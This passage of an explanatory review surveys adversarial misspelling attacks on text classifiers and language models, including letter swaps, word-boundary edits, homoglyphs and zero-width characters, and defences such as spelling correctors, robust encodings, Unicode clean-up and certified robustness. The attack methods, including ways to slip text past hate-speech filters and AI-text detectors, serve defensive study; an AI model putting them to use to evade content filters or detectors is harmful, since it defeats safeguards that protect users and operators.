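These tests used ordinary spelling errors. *Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023) tested whether general-purpose models could restore 418 scrambled passages from recent news without being trained for the task. When the first and last letters of each word stayed in place, GPT-4 removed 97% of the edit distance between the scrambled and original text, GPT-3.5 removed 91% and Llama 2 removed 71%. When every letter could move, GPT-4 still removed 96%, but GPT-3.5 fell to 78%. These figures measure edits rather than words, so they cannot be compared with the semi-character network's 98.96%. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt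 LLM Reasoning* (2026), a dictionary method that did not use context restored only 67% to 70% of the altered words in prompts.

A misspelling changes a language model's tokens, a problem the semi-character network avoids. *KeySense* (2026) describes a small model that corrects single words typed on a touchscreen. Through training on artificial typing errors, the model learns to repair distorted sequences of tokens instead of making simple changes to letters.

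The semi-character design is now used mainly as a baseline. *TiSpell* (2025), a study of Tibetan, found that the design did poorly when errors affected whole syllables, and that correctors built on pre-trained language models did better.

### What context adds and when it misleads

How much context helps depends on how far the letters narrow down the choice. *Word Form Matters* (Wang et al., 2025) found that as Llama models process a jumbled word, their internal representation of it comes to resemble that of the original from layer to layer. Removing all the surrounding words made almost no difference. But the study tested only words of at least ten letters, which rarely have the same letters as another word. The results might be quite different for "form" or "mss", which could each stand for more than one word.

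A corrector needs context to recover ambiguous words, but context favours the word people would expect. When Sperduti and Moreo hid "enquire" in the sentence "I enquire, as I sit down on the floor beside him", BERT ranked the name "Enrique" higher. Both words fit the grammar, and nothing else in the sentence rules out the name. BERT was not much more accurate on common words than on rare ones (the correlation between word frequency and accuracy was about 0.1), so a corrector can't identify the risky cases by looking for rare words.

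Context can also hide a failure. Keller and colleagues attacked a headline that began "China gives US regulators access", turning its end into "to tufai rsxrdeo". BERT-Defense changed the headline to "haine gave us regulators space to turn us over", which is mostly English but has lost the meaning. Pyspellchecker left "rsxrdeo" unchanged, so a reader could see that something was wrong. People can make the same kind of mistake as BERT-Defense. One paid participant who tried to restore the headline ended it with "escape to dubai suborder".

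## Correction accuracy and worst-case robustness

A corrector can restore 99% of misspelled words and still leave an attacker many ways to fool the classifier. The 99% is an average over random misspellings, but an attacker can try one misspelling after another and keep whichever works.

Suppose that each possible edit to a review has a 1% chance of getting past the corrector and changing the label. The review of the "triumph" allows 27 interior swaps. If the chances are independent, the probability that none of the swaps works is

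0.99²⁷ ≈ 76%.

The same review allows 962 insertions of a lowercase letter inside its five longer words. If a corrector had a 99% chance of fixing each insertion, independently of the others, its chance of fixing all of them would be 0.99⁹⁶², or less than 0.01%. Real attacks fail more often than this, because edits to the same word tend to succeed or fail together. But average accuracy still matters less as the number of edits an attacker can try grows.

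Robust accuracy takes this into account. If A(x) is the set of all versions of a text x that the attacker can produce, and y is the right label, then

robust accuracy = average over all texts of min 1[C(W(x′)) = y],

where the minimum covers every x′ in A(x), and 1[…] is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. One successful edit is enough to make the minimum 0, however many others fail.

In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) tested Laya, a model that chooses between options described in words, with random and worst-case typos. After further training, Laya made the right choice for 97.3% of a set of short Portuguese requests. Random typos in 10% of the words lowered this to 94.4%. Brom then searched for the most damaging typos in 200 requests. One typo changed the model's decision in 27.5% of them, two in 59% and three in 77.5%. High confidence did not mean that a decision was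 robust. Among the decisions that changed, the median probability Laya had assigned to its original choice was 0.9999.

### Sensitivity

An attacker who can make the corrector produce many different outputs has more chances to find one that the classifier gets wrong. Pruthi and colleagues call this property of a corrector its sensitivity. To measure it, they picked a random word in a sentence and made every possible edit of one type to that word. They ran the corrector on each version, counted the distinct inputs that reached the classifier, and averaged over many sentences:

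sensitivity = average of (distinct inputs to the classifier) / (edits tried).

Two outputs count as the same input if the classifier can't tell them apart. For example, a word-level classifier treats all unknown words alike.

Suppose "downbeat" is missing from the corrector's main vocabulary, and an attacker tries ten misspellings of it against BERT. The invented results below show how the three fallbacks for unknown words might behave.

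| Fallback | Output for the ten misspellings | Wrong outputs | Distinct outputs | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | the ten misspellings, unchanged | 10 | 10 | 10/10 = 1.0 |
| Background network | "downbeat" seven times, three different wrong words | 3 | 4 | 4/10 = 0.4 |
| Neutral word | "a" ten times | 10 | 1 | 1/10 = 0.1 |

The neutral fallback never restores the word, but it gives BERT the same text for every attempt. If BERT labels the review correctly with "a" in place of "downbeat", all ten attempts fail. The background network usually restores the word, but an attacker can choose among its three mistakes, and one of them might change the label.

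Sensitivity can't be lower than 1 divided by the number of edits. "Beautiful" allows six swaps, so even a perfect corrector would have a sensitivity of 1/6, or about 17%, for swaps in that word. The same word allows roughly two hundred insertions, so the minimum for insertions is about 0.5%. Sensitivity is therefore useful for comparing correctors on the same type of edit, but it doesn't show which type is most dangerous.

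Low sensitivity is also not enough on its own. A corrector that replaced every word with "a" would have the lowest possible sensitivity, but it would remove the words the classifier needs.

### How well the defences protected BERT

Pruthi and colleagues compared their correctors with the spell checker After the Deadline and with two ways of training the classifier itself. In data augmentation, they added randomly misspelled reviews to BERT's training examples. In adversarial training, they repeatedly searched for misspelled reviews that fooled the current model and trained it on those. The table shows the percentage of reviews that BERT classified correctly. In the mixed attacks, the attacker could use any of the four edits.

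| Defence | No attack | One swap | Two swaps | One mixed edit | Two mixed edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 64.1 | 47.4 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Data augmentation | 90.2 | 68.3 | 50.6 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Adversarial training | 89.6 | 69.2 | 52.9 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| After the Deadline | 89.0 | 84.5 | 84.5 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Network, pass-through | 89.8 | 85.5 | 83.9 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Network, background | 89.3 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
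| Network, neutral word | 88.3 | 88.3 | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

With the neutral fallback, BERT's accuracy was 88.3% whether the attacker made zero, one or two swaps. Swaps don't change the semi-character network's input, so BERT should receive the same text however many the attacker makes. The only loss is the 2-point drop that the corrector causes on clean reviews.

The other edits do change the input. One mixed edit lowered accuracy to 75.0%, and two lowered it to 68.0%. Both figures are much higher than BERT's accuracy without a defence, but an attacker could still add 13 percentage points to the error rate with a single edit.

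Adversarial training raised accuracy under one swap from 64.1% to only 69.2%. Against two mixed edits, BERT was less accurate with either training method than with no defence. The models learned their misspelled training examples well but failed when the attacker misspelled other words. Such training may be more useful against ordinary typos. Brom found that training on randomly misspelled text improved Laya's accuracy on such text without lowering it on clean text.

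The spell checker After the Deadline was the best defence against a single keyboard edit, with 80.0% accuracy compared with 78.8% for the neutral fallback. Against a single dropped letter, its accuracy was only 73.0%, compared with 81.1% for the neutral fallback. An attacker who can choose any edit can use the kind the spell checker handles worst, so handling one kind well helps little against mixed attacks.

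### Why the most accurate recogniser was not the most robust

The background fallback made the fewest word errors, but BERT was more accurate with the neutral fallback when the attacker could choose the edit. Sensitivity helps explain why, especially when BERT is compared with a word-level classifier. All figures in the table are percentages for mixed edits.

| Fallback | Sensitivity, BERT | Accuracy after one edit, BERT | Sensitivity, word-level | Accuracy after one edit, word-level |
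|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 30.3 | 68.0 | 11.3 | 63.2 |
| Background network | 14.7 | 73.0 | 13.1 | 59.6 |
| Neutral word | 11.3 | 75.0 | 11.3 | 63.2 |

Pass-through was the worst of the three for BERT, which can tell the uncorrected misspellings apart. The word-level classifier can't, so pass-through did as well as the neutral word there. The background network restored the most words but was the least robust choice for that classifier, because its mistakes were real words that the classifier could tell apart.

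The neutral fallback was best or joint best against one mixed edit for all four kinds of classifier tested. Restoring more words still helped in some cases. Under swaps alone, BERT did slightly better with the background network than with the neutral word. The differences between the fallbacks are small, and three correctors are a small sample for a general rule.

Wrong corrections can also do more damage than misspellings. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* reports this for language models, where a fluent wrong word changed the meaning without showing, as a misspelling does, that something was unusual.

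### The cost on clean text

Replacing a word with a neutral one is reasonable in a film review, where many words have little to do with the verdict, but riskier when every name matters. Pruthi and colleagues also tested their correctors on paraphrase detection, in which BERT predicts whether two sentences mean the same thing. They measured the percentage of 200 sentence pairs that BERT classified correctly.

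| Defence | No attack | One mixed edit | Two mixed edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 60.0 | 31.0 |
| After the Deadline | 89.9 | 75.8 | 61.6 |
| Network, pass-through | 89.0 | 84.5 | 81.5 |
| Network, neutral word | 84.0 | 82.5 | 82.5 |

The neutral fallback lowered accuracy by 5 points on unattacked text because it replaced some correctly spelled names with "a". If one sentence says that Peterson resigned and the other says that Sorensen did, this replacement removes the only difference between them. Pass-through preserved such names and did better overall, except when the attacker could make two edits, where the neutral fallback led by one point.

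*The Signal in the Noise* (Hassan, Wong and Woh, 2026) presents a corrector for medical abstracts that changes a word only if the best candidate scores higher than the original by a set margin. It also protects short words, abbreviations and codes such as "IL-6". In a test on 2,104 words, it corrected 94.61% of the artificial errors and damaged none of the correct words.

Hassan and colleagues also measured the corrector's effect on a simple topic classifier, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives each topic equal weight. Random errors lowered the score from 0.7732 to 0.7654, and the corrector raised it to 0.7717. On clean abstracts, the corrector lowered the score only to 0.7721. But they did not test the corrector against an attacker, who could look for misspellings that it leaves unchanged.

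Another option is to limit the possible outputs. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies attacks on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The strongest text-cleaning method mapped each instruction to the nearest command in a fixed, approved set. However, the robot then couldn't follow valid instructions outside the set, and the method sometimes chose the wrong command.

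### An edit in every word

Pruthi and colleagues allowed at most two edits per review. Jones and colleagues let the attacker make one edit in every word, including short ones like "the". The attacker could add, drop or swap interior letters, or replace one with any other letter, but had to leave the first and last letters in place.

This allows far more versions of a text, because the choices for each word multiply. "The" and "was" each have 78 possible spellings under these rules, counting the correct one, while "movie" has 182 and "miserable" has 390. The sentence "the movie was miserable" therefore has

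78 × 182 × 78 × 390 = 431,842,320

versions. Film reviews had about 10⁹⁷ versions on average, compared with about 5 million when the attacker could edit only two words.

Jones and colleagues tested the semi-character network with the neutral fallback, again placing it in front of BERT. They used six tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests. One was on film reviews, two were on paraphrases, two on whether one sentence follows from another, and one on whether a sentence answers a question.

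The system averaged 78.2% on clean text and 35.3% under attack. Its best result under attack was 53.2%, on film reviews. BERT without a defence averaged 6.6% under attack, and data augmentation raised this only to 12.2%.

Even 35.3% probably overestimates robust accuracy, because the attack didn't search every possible edit. It changed one word at a time, tried only a small sample of edits for each, and kept the five most promising versions at each step.

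### Giving similar words the same code

Jones and colleagues' alternative, called robust encodings, does not try to guess the original word. Words that an attacker could turn into the same misspelling can share a code, and the classifier learns to work with the codes instead of the words. The method has five steps:

1. Take a vocabulary of 100,000 common words.
2. Find pairs of words that share a possible misspelling.
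3. Divide the vocabulary into groups and give each group a code.
4. Give each misspelling the code of the most common word it could have come from.
5. Train the classifier on text in which codes replace the words.

For BERT, the code is the most common word in the group, so that BERT can use what it has already learned about that word. A string that could not have come from any word in the vocabulary becomes a mask symbol, which BERT treats as a blank.

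A good set of codes needs stability, meaning that editing a word rarely changes its code, and fidelity, meaning that the codes preserve enough of the differences between words for the classifier to do its job. If all words had the same code, stability would be perfect but the classifier would be useless. The classifier could distinguish every word if each had its own code, but an attacker could then often change a word's code by misspelling it.

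Consider a vocabulary that contains only "at", "aunt" and "abet". Each pair shares a misspelling:

- "Aut" could come from "at" or "aunt".
- "Aet" could come from "at" or "abet".
- "Abnt" could come from "aunt" or "abet".

"At" is the most common of the three words and "abet" the rarest, so "aut" and "aet" get the code for "at", and "abnt" gets the code for "aunt". The table shows how many different codes an attacker could produce from each word, including the word's own code.

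| Groups | Codes from "at" | Codes from "aunt" | Codes from "abet" | Words the classifier can distinguish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at, aunt and abet together | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| each word separate | 1 | 2 | 3 | all three |
| at and aunt together, abet separate | 1 | 1 | 2 | "abet" from the other two |

The last grouping is a compromise. An attacker can change only the code of "abet", a rare word, and the classifier can still recognise "abet" when it is spelled correctly.

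To find such compromises in a large vocabulary, Jones and colleagues gave both properties a score. If p(w) is the frequency of a word w and k(w) is the number of codes an attacker can produce from it, then

stability = −Σ p(w)k(w).

A common word with several possible codes lowers this score more than a rare one does.

Fidelity falls when words share a code, by an amount that depends on how common they are. For two words with frequencies a and b, their formula gives a loss of

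2ab / (a + b).

The loss is 0.01 if each word makes up 1% of the text, but only about 0.0002 if one makes up 1% and the other 0.01%. Grouping a rare word with a common one therefore adds little loss, because the classifier will treat the code almost as if it were the common word, and will usually be right.

The researchers tried two ways of forming the groups. One considers only stability and puts all words linked by a chain of shared misspellings in the same group. "At" and "about" share no misspelling, but both share one with "abet", so all three get the same code. The other starts with every word in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups that most improve a weighted sum of stability and fidelity when combined, until no merger would improve it.

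### Computing worst-case accuracy

With robust encodings, BERT receives only the codes for a review's words, so there is no need to run it on 10⁹⁷ versions of the review, which would be impossible. Instead, a program can list the codes that each word could produce, form every combination, and run BERT on each. If BERT gives the right label every time, no permitted edit can change its answer.

Suppose "the", "movie" and "was" each have one possible code and "miserable" has two. The 431,842,320 versions of the sentence then produce only 1 × 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 different inputs, so checking both inputs covers every version.

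With the codes that balanced stability and fidelity, 66% of the film reviews had only one possible combination, compared with 25% of the texts in one of the tasks about whether one sentence follows from another. Most texts in both tasks had fewer than nine combinations. Across all six tasks, only 0.009% of the texts had more than 10,000, and the researchers counted those as successful attacks without checking them.

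This shortcut works because each word's code depends only on that word. The semi-character network also uses the surrounding words, so misspelling one word can change its output for another. Checking the network fully would mean trying combinations of misspellings across the whole sentence.

The table shows average accuracy over the six tasks. The attack column gives the result of the limited search, and the last column gives the exact worst case.

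| System | Clean text | Under attack | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2% | 6.6% | not computable |
| Corrector and BERT | 78.2% | 35.3% | not computable |
| Codes for stability only | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Codes balancing both | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The balanced codes guaranteed 71.3% accuracy against every edit the rules allowed, about twice what the corrector achieved against a weak attack. However, they lowered BERT's accuracy on clean text by about 10 points, from 86.2% to 76.1%. The corrector also lowered clean accuracy, to 78.2%, which was only about 2 points higher than with the codes.

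The drop in clean accuracy varied by task. On one paraphrase task, it fell from 91.3% to 85.0%. On one of the tasks that test whether one sentence follows from another, it fell further, from 84.6% to 69.1%, probably because the answer can depend on a single word.

On film reviews, the codes guaranteed 80.7% accuracy even if the attacker edited every word. Pruthi and colleagues' best result against one mixed edit in the whole review was 75.0%. Editing just four words per text was enough to bring accuracy down to the worst case.

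In later tests by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, both the corrector and the codes worked only under the usual constraints on the attacker.

### An exact guarantee against jumbles

Grouping words is much simpler if the attacker can only reorder interior letters, because two words can then become the same jumble only if they have the same signature. Jones and colleagues could therefore give each signature its own code, so that words share a code only if they can become the same jumble.

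Jumbling a word leaves its signature unchanged, so it cannot change a code that depends only on the signature. If no vocabulary word shares a word's signature, every jumble of that word becomes the same mask symbol. BERT therefore receives the same input before and after an attack, so its worst-case accuracy equals its accuracy on clean text.

For ordinary BERT, the researchers used a limited search that tried five random jumbles of a word at each step. This table describes each task by what BERT has to decide.

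| Task | BERT, clean | BERT, under attack | BERT with codes, clean and worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 93.8% | 28.1% | 93.2% |
| Do two news sentences mean the same? | 87.7% | 15.9% | 87.7% |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 91.2% | 33.0% | 86.9% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (varied sources) | 84.3% | 4.9% | 75.9% |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 88.9% | 6.2% | 83.4% |
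| Does one sentence follow from another? (smaller test) | 71.1% | 5.8% | 61.4% |
| Average | 86.2% | 15.7% | 81.4% |

The codes lowered accuracy on clean text by 4.8 points on average, but jumbling the letters then caused no further loss. The drop was less than a point on film reviews, and there was none on sentences from news articles.

The main disadvantage is that BERT can't distinguish words that share a code. It receives "from" whether the writer wrote "form" or "from", and the codes also merge "trial" with "trail" and "except" with "expect". This seldom matters for a film review. But "The trial was long" and "The trail was long" become identical, so BERT will probably classify each as following from the other.

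BERT can still infer the meaning of a shared code from the rest of the sentence, and words that share a code make up only about one word in 40 of ordinary English. Part of the loss may instead come from names and rare words outside the vocabulary, which all become the same mask symbol. The published results don't separate the two causes.

The semi-character network is also unaffected by jumbles if it uses the neutral fallback, and it can use context to choose between "form" and "from" before the text reaches BERT. The codes are simpler and don't require training a separate network, but they leave that choice to the classifier. Sperduti and Moreo's later experiment with sorted text suggests that a classifier can make that choice well with enough training.

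### Later guarantees

Later researchers have looked for guarantees that don't require a fixed vocabulary of codes. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, limit how much a single edit can change a classifier's scores. Let m be the gap between the score of the right label and that of its closest rival, and let G be the most that one edit can change this gap. The label is then safe from at least

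⌊m/G⌋ edits,

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the gap is 2.5 and each edit can change it by at most 1, two edits can't reverse the order of the labels.

The researchers trained a small network to sort news articles by topic. It classified 74.80% of clean articles correctly, and the method could guarantee correct classification for 38.80% under any one edit and 13.93% under any two. Levenshtein distance counts a letter swap as two edits, so the 13.93% guarantee is the one that covers a single swap. These guarantees understate the network's robustness, since it still classified 62.07% of the articles correctly when the researchers tried every possible single edit.

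Limiting the effect of each edit also made the network less accurate. On clean film reviews, similar networks reached 86% to 89% accuracy without the limit and 63% to 67% with it. However, the method could not guarantee anything about the networks without the limit.

The method works on convolutional networks, which process short stretches of characters, but not on models like BERT. One obstacle is that changing a single letter can alter how the tokenizer divides a word.

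Other methods avoid this problem by counting changes to words or tokens instead of letters. *CluCERT* (2025) applies this approach to large language models. Its guarantee covers a limited number of replaced tokens, but not added or removed ones.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) covers all three kinds of change for RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. The system deletes random tokens from a text, has RoBERTa classify what is left, repeats this many times, and outputs the most frequent label. If an attacker changes only a few tokens, random deletion will often remove them, leaving a text that the original could also have produced. A large enough majority for one label therefore guarantees that a limited number of edits can't change the result.

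The guarantee is statistical because it relies on a sample of 4,000 random deletions per text. Deleting more tokens makes the system more robust but leaves RoBERTa with less text to classify. *AdaptDel* therefore deletes a larger share of long texts, which can lose more words and still be understandable. Its guarantee covered over 50% more edits on average than those of earlier methods, while accuracy on clean text fell by no more than 2%.

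However, counting edits in tokens works poorly for letter swaps, because a swap that splits a one-token word into three tokens uses up three of the edits the guarantee covers.

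## Edits to word ends, spaces, characters and whole words

Most of the methods described so far depend on the usual attack constraints. An attacker who ignores them can write misspellings that people still read easily but that no longer lead a corrector to the right word. Take "garden", whose signature is (g, ader, n):

| Assumption | Edit that breaks it | Result | What the corrector finds |
|---|---|---|---|
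| First letters stay | swap the first two letters | agrden | signature (a, degr, n), no match |
| Last letters stay | swap the last two letters | gardne | signature (g, adnr, e), which matches "grande" |
| Spaces stay | add a space | gar den | two correct words, one of them a fish |
| Spaces stay | remove a space | thegarden | nine letters, no match |
| Only English letters | use a Cyrillic "a" | looks like "garden" | a character that no English word contains |
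| Only English letters | add an invisible character | looks like "garden" | seven characters instead of six |
| One edit per word | double three letters | gaarrdden | three edits from "garden", beyond a two-edit search |

The all-letters key can recover "garden" from "agrden", but it also returns "danger", "gander", "ranged" and "grande". Replacing the first letter can be worse. One slip on the keyboard turns "garden" into "harden", which most correctors will leave unchanged because it is a word.

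### Lifting one constraint at a time

Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured how much two defences for BERT depend on these assumptions. The defences were Pruthi and colleagues' corrector and Jones and colleagues' robust encodings, which give similar words a shared code. The attacker could insert, delete or replace up to ten characters in each film review. The table shows the attack success rate with all five constraints in place, with one lifted at a time, and with all five lifted.

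| Constraint lifted | Corrector | Robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| Leave short words alone | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| Edit each word at most once | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| Leave last letters alone | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| Leave first letters alone | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Use only lowercase English letters | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| All five | 100% | 100% |

With all the constraints in place, attacks barely reduced BERT's accuracy when it used robust encodings, from 83.94% of reviews classified correctly to about 83%. With the corrector, its accuracy fell from 88.53% to about 26%. Without a defence, it fell from 92.43% to about 3%.

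Pruthi and colleagues reported better results for the corrector than this 70.34%, but they allowed only two edits per review and replaced letters only with their neighbours on the keyboard. We can also learn little about letter swaps from the 70.34%, because a swap takes two edits in this attack and an attacker limited to one edit per word can't make any.

Letting the attacker edit short words made no difference to robust encodings, because Jones and colleagues had designed the codes for such an attacker. Allowing several edits per word also did little damage. The first and last letters matter much more, because Jones and colleagues grouped words by the misspellings they share when both of those letters stay fixed. A change at either end can therefore give a word the wrong code or none at all.

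The attack used only characters that occur in the data, which include spaces, digits and punctuation marks. Under Jones and colleagues' rules, no vocabulary word can become "beaut1ful", so BERT receives a blank instead. An attacker can therefore remove almost any word from the classifier's input with a single character, while people can still read the word.

How much this matters depends on whether an attacker must keep every word readable, as the constraints assume, or only preserve the meaning of the whole text, as Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue. Without the constraints, their attacks on the corrector had a smaller average edit distance (1.28 instead of 2.08) and scored higher on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning (0.90 instead of 0.85). Warrington and colleagues' reading experiment also supports Abad Rocamora and colleagues on end letters, since most readers could understand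 words like "rpoblem".

The case for testing unconstrained edits is weaker for short words. An attacker who may edit "not" can turn it into "now" and change the text's correct label. An automatic similarity score can miss this, so some of the attacks counted as successes in the unconstrained test may not have caused real classifier errors. But it would be unwise to build a spam filter that assumes spammers never edit a first letter or a space.

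### Finding the word boundaries again

A corrector that works word by word can't repair "gar den" or "thegarden", because it never looks up the right string. It would first have to identify where the words begin and end.

One way is to remove the spaces and look for the most probable division into words. A string of n letters has n − 1 places where a space could go, so there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible divisions, or 256 for "thegarden". A program can avoid trying them all by working from left to right. Let B(j) be the score of the best division of the first j letters, with B(0) = 1. Then

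B(j) = max over i < j of B(i) × P(letters i + 1 to j),

where P is the frequency of that piece as a word, or zero if it isn't one. This takes only n(n + 1)/2 lookups, or 45 for "thegarden".

The same calculation can rejoin "gar den". Suppose "garden" makes up one word in 10,000, "den" one in 100,000 and "gar" one in 10 million (these frequencies are invented). The single word scores 10⁻⁴ and the pair scores 10⁻¹², so the program chooses "garden".

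The program can also look up each piece by its signature, which lets it repair swaps at the same time. In "thegadren", the piece "gadren" has the same signature as "garden". But each extra piece is another chance to match the wrong word, and matching by edit distance would add many more candidates.

Re-segmentation can also damage clean text, since it treats every space as a possible error. "Not able" and "notable" contain the same letters, and removing the space turns a criticism into praise. The surrounding words often show which was meant, so a corrector should consider whole sentences here, as Keller and colleagues' BERT-Defense does when it compares several ways of dividing a text.

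Some attackers insert a visible separator instead of a space, as in "gar_den". *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025), a study of hate-speech filters, suggests splitting text at underscores as well as spaces, but notes that this would wrongly split text where the writer intended the underscore. Splitting would also leave "gar" and "den" as separate words. Deleting the underscore works better for this attack, but it would turn "good_film" into "goodfilm".

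### Look-alike and invisible characters

Computers store each character as a number, called its code point. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "a" have different code points, but most fonts draw them identically. Such pairs are called homoglyphs. Other characters are invisible, such as the zero-width space, which marks a place where a line may break.

Look-alike characters and zero-width spaces change a model's tokens even though the text looks the same. They can also make a text too long for the model. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) tested detectors that score only the first 512 tokens of a text. This limit truncated 5.2% of the clean texts, 87.3% of those with look-alikes and 99.4% of those with zero-width spaces.

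Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, tested such edits on Laya, the decision model that Brom had attacked with typos. They altered 566 short texts, such as customer messages, and counted how many of the model's right answers each edit changed. These are the results for a version that they had trained further:

| Edit | Right answers lost |
|---|---|
| Zero-width space after every character | 72% |
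| Full-width forms of the letters | 71% |
| Cyrillic look-alike for every letter that has one | 57% |
| Accents added to letters | 12.4% |
| Greek look-alikes for 30% of letters | 11.8% |
| Cyrillic look-alikes for 10% of letters | 5.7% |

The more an edit increased the number of tokens, the more damage it tended to do, with a rank correlation of 0.96 across 16 edits. An edit's visibility to people made little difference to the model. The texts were synthetic and a language model wrote the labels, so the exact percentages may not hold for real messages.

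Larger language models may handle such edits better. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) reports that they are surprisingly robust to character noise, including invisible characters. But *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) finds that popular models recognise only some look-alike characters. An attacker can test several look-alikes of the digit 7 on a model, for example, and use one that it fails to recognise.

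### Cleaning up the characters

The usual remedy is to convert the text to a standard form before correcting it. *Data interference* (2025) describes the four Unicode normalisation forms. NFC and NFD only unify different encodings of the same character, such as "é" stored as one code point or as "e" plus an accent. NFKC and NFKD also replace stylistic variants with ordinary letters.

*No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026) notes that NFKC affects only compatibility variants. It does not change look-alikes such as the Cyrillic "a", which is a separate letter from the Latin "a".

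| Character | What NFKC does | What else a filter needs |
|---|---|---|
| Full-width "g" | changes it to "g" | nothing |
| Blackletter "T" | changes it to "T" | nothing |
| Cyrillic "a" | leaves it unchanged | a table of look-alikes |
| Zero-width space | leaves it unchanged | a rule that deletes invisible characters |

*Stringalign* (2026) explains that Unicode publishes lists of look-alike characters. A program can use them to map each character to a standard representative, so that strings that look alike become identical. The result, called a skeleton, isn't always normal spelling. Unicode's list maps "m" to "rn", so "modem" and "modern" have the same skeleton. This helps detect fake web addresses, but it means a corrector can't tell the two words apart from their skeletons. A smaller table that only maps foreign letters to English ones avoids this problem.

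*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-written text, combines the steps in this order:

1. Replace look-alikes using a table that covers Cyrillic, Greek, full-width and stylised letters.
2. Convert curly quotation marks, dashes and fractions to plain characters.
3. Separate accents from their letters and remove them.
4. Delete all invisible format characters.
5. Reduce repeated spaces to one.

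The steps take almost no computing time, and running them a second time changes nothing. In the study, they helped when applied to incoming text but not to the training data, because there they removed the altered examples the detector could have learned from.

Khan and P found that such rules work much better when they cover more kinds of character changes. Twelve Unicode tricks made Laya lose 34.9% of its right answers on average. A narrow filter that removed zero-width spaces and replaced Cyrillic look-alikes reduced the loss to 23.7%. A broad one that also applied NFKC, replaced Greek letters and removed accents and other invisible characters reduced it to 1.5%. Neither filter lowered accuracy on clean text. However, the researchers knew which kinds of attack they would test when they wrote the broad filter, so it might do less well against a trick they hadn't thought of.

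Clean-up can't undo every edit that the "lowercase English letters" constraint rules out. The digit in "beaut1ful" and the space in "gar den" are ordinary characters, so no Unicode rule will remove them. A table that changes every 1 to "i" would repair "beaut1ful" but corrupt prices and dates.

The rules can also damage legitimate text. NFKC turns "10²" into "102", and removing accents turns "résumé" into "resume". *grapheme-kit* (2026), a toolkit for Tamil and Sinhala, deletes the invisible characters that control how letters join in Tamil. In Persian, one of these characters is part of the standard spelling of many words, so a filter needs different rules for the two languages.

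A filter also cannot reject every word that mixes alphabets. Unicode's security rules treat such words as a warning sign, but *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026) notes that they are common in Uzbek, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. The warning is therefore of little use for detecting attacks in such text.

### Synonyms, paraphrases and reordered words

An attacker can also leave the spelling alone and change the words. The review "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness" could become "A victory, unrelenting and lovely in its downbeat darkness". Every word is in the dictionary and fits its context. A corrector has nothing to detect, so it passes the altered text x′ on unchanged:

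W(x′) = x′, and therefore C(W(x′)) = C(x′).

The system is then exactly as vulnerable as the classifier alone. Reordering the words has the same effect, because each word keeps its spelling and signature. A paraphrase changes both the words and their order.

Checking every word against its context, as correctors do for real-word errors, wouldn't help much. "Trail" looks odd next to "jury", but "lovely" fits the review. Even if a program flagged a change, many different sentences could have been the original, whereas "beuatiful" has one obvious correction.

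Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, also conclude that spell checkers are ineffective against synonyms, so they train the classifier to be less sensitive to word changes. During training, they penalise the network according to the largest effect that a small change in a word's vector could have on the network's output. On long film reviews, certified accuracy under synonym substitution was 84.3%, about 17 points higher than with an earlier method. They tested only fairly small networks, and the result covers only substitutes whose vectors are close to the original word's.

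Synonym attacks often change the meaning of the text, which is a weakness. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite an earlier study that found this in 56.5% of one method's attacks. Words with similar numerical representations in a model are not always synonyms.

### Training on character edits

If a corrector can't restore the text, the classifier has to process it as it is. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on film reviews altered with the most misleading single-character edit they could find anywhere in the text, including at the ends of words. For comparison, they trained other copies of BERT on reviews with altered words. The table shows averages over five training runs for each method.

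| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Success of one-character attack | Success of word attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.43% | 64.02% | 95.16% |
| On character edits | 87.20% | 20.34% | 95.17% |
| On word changes | 80.94% | 67.34% | 71.36% |

Training on character edits raised BERT's accuracy on reviews under a one-character attack from about 33% to about 69%, but lowered its accuracy on clean reviews by 5 points. Training on either character edits or word changes gave no protection against the other.

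The corrector did much worse against unrestricted edits. Every attack on it succeeded, with an average edit distance of 1.28. Since each attack needed at least one edit, at most 28% can have needed two or more, so a single-character edit was enough to cause an error on at least 72% of the correctly classified reviews. The figure was 20.34% after training on character edits and 64.02% for BERT with no defence. The corrector seems to have made BERT easier to attack outside the conditions it was built for.

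This is a much better result for adversarial training than that of Pruthi and colleagues, who found that accuracy under one mixed edit barely rose. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used a different training method, which also rewards the model for giving the same answer before and after an edit, and this may explain part of the gap. But they tested the model with the same one-character attack they had trained it on, and another kind of edit might do more damage. Khan and P found that training Laya on typos, look-alikes and zero-width spaces reduced its losses from other Unicode tricks by only 3.7 points, from 34.7%. The broad filter was far more effective against those tricks.

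### Guarantees that don't depend on the spelling

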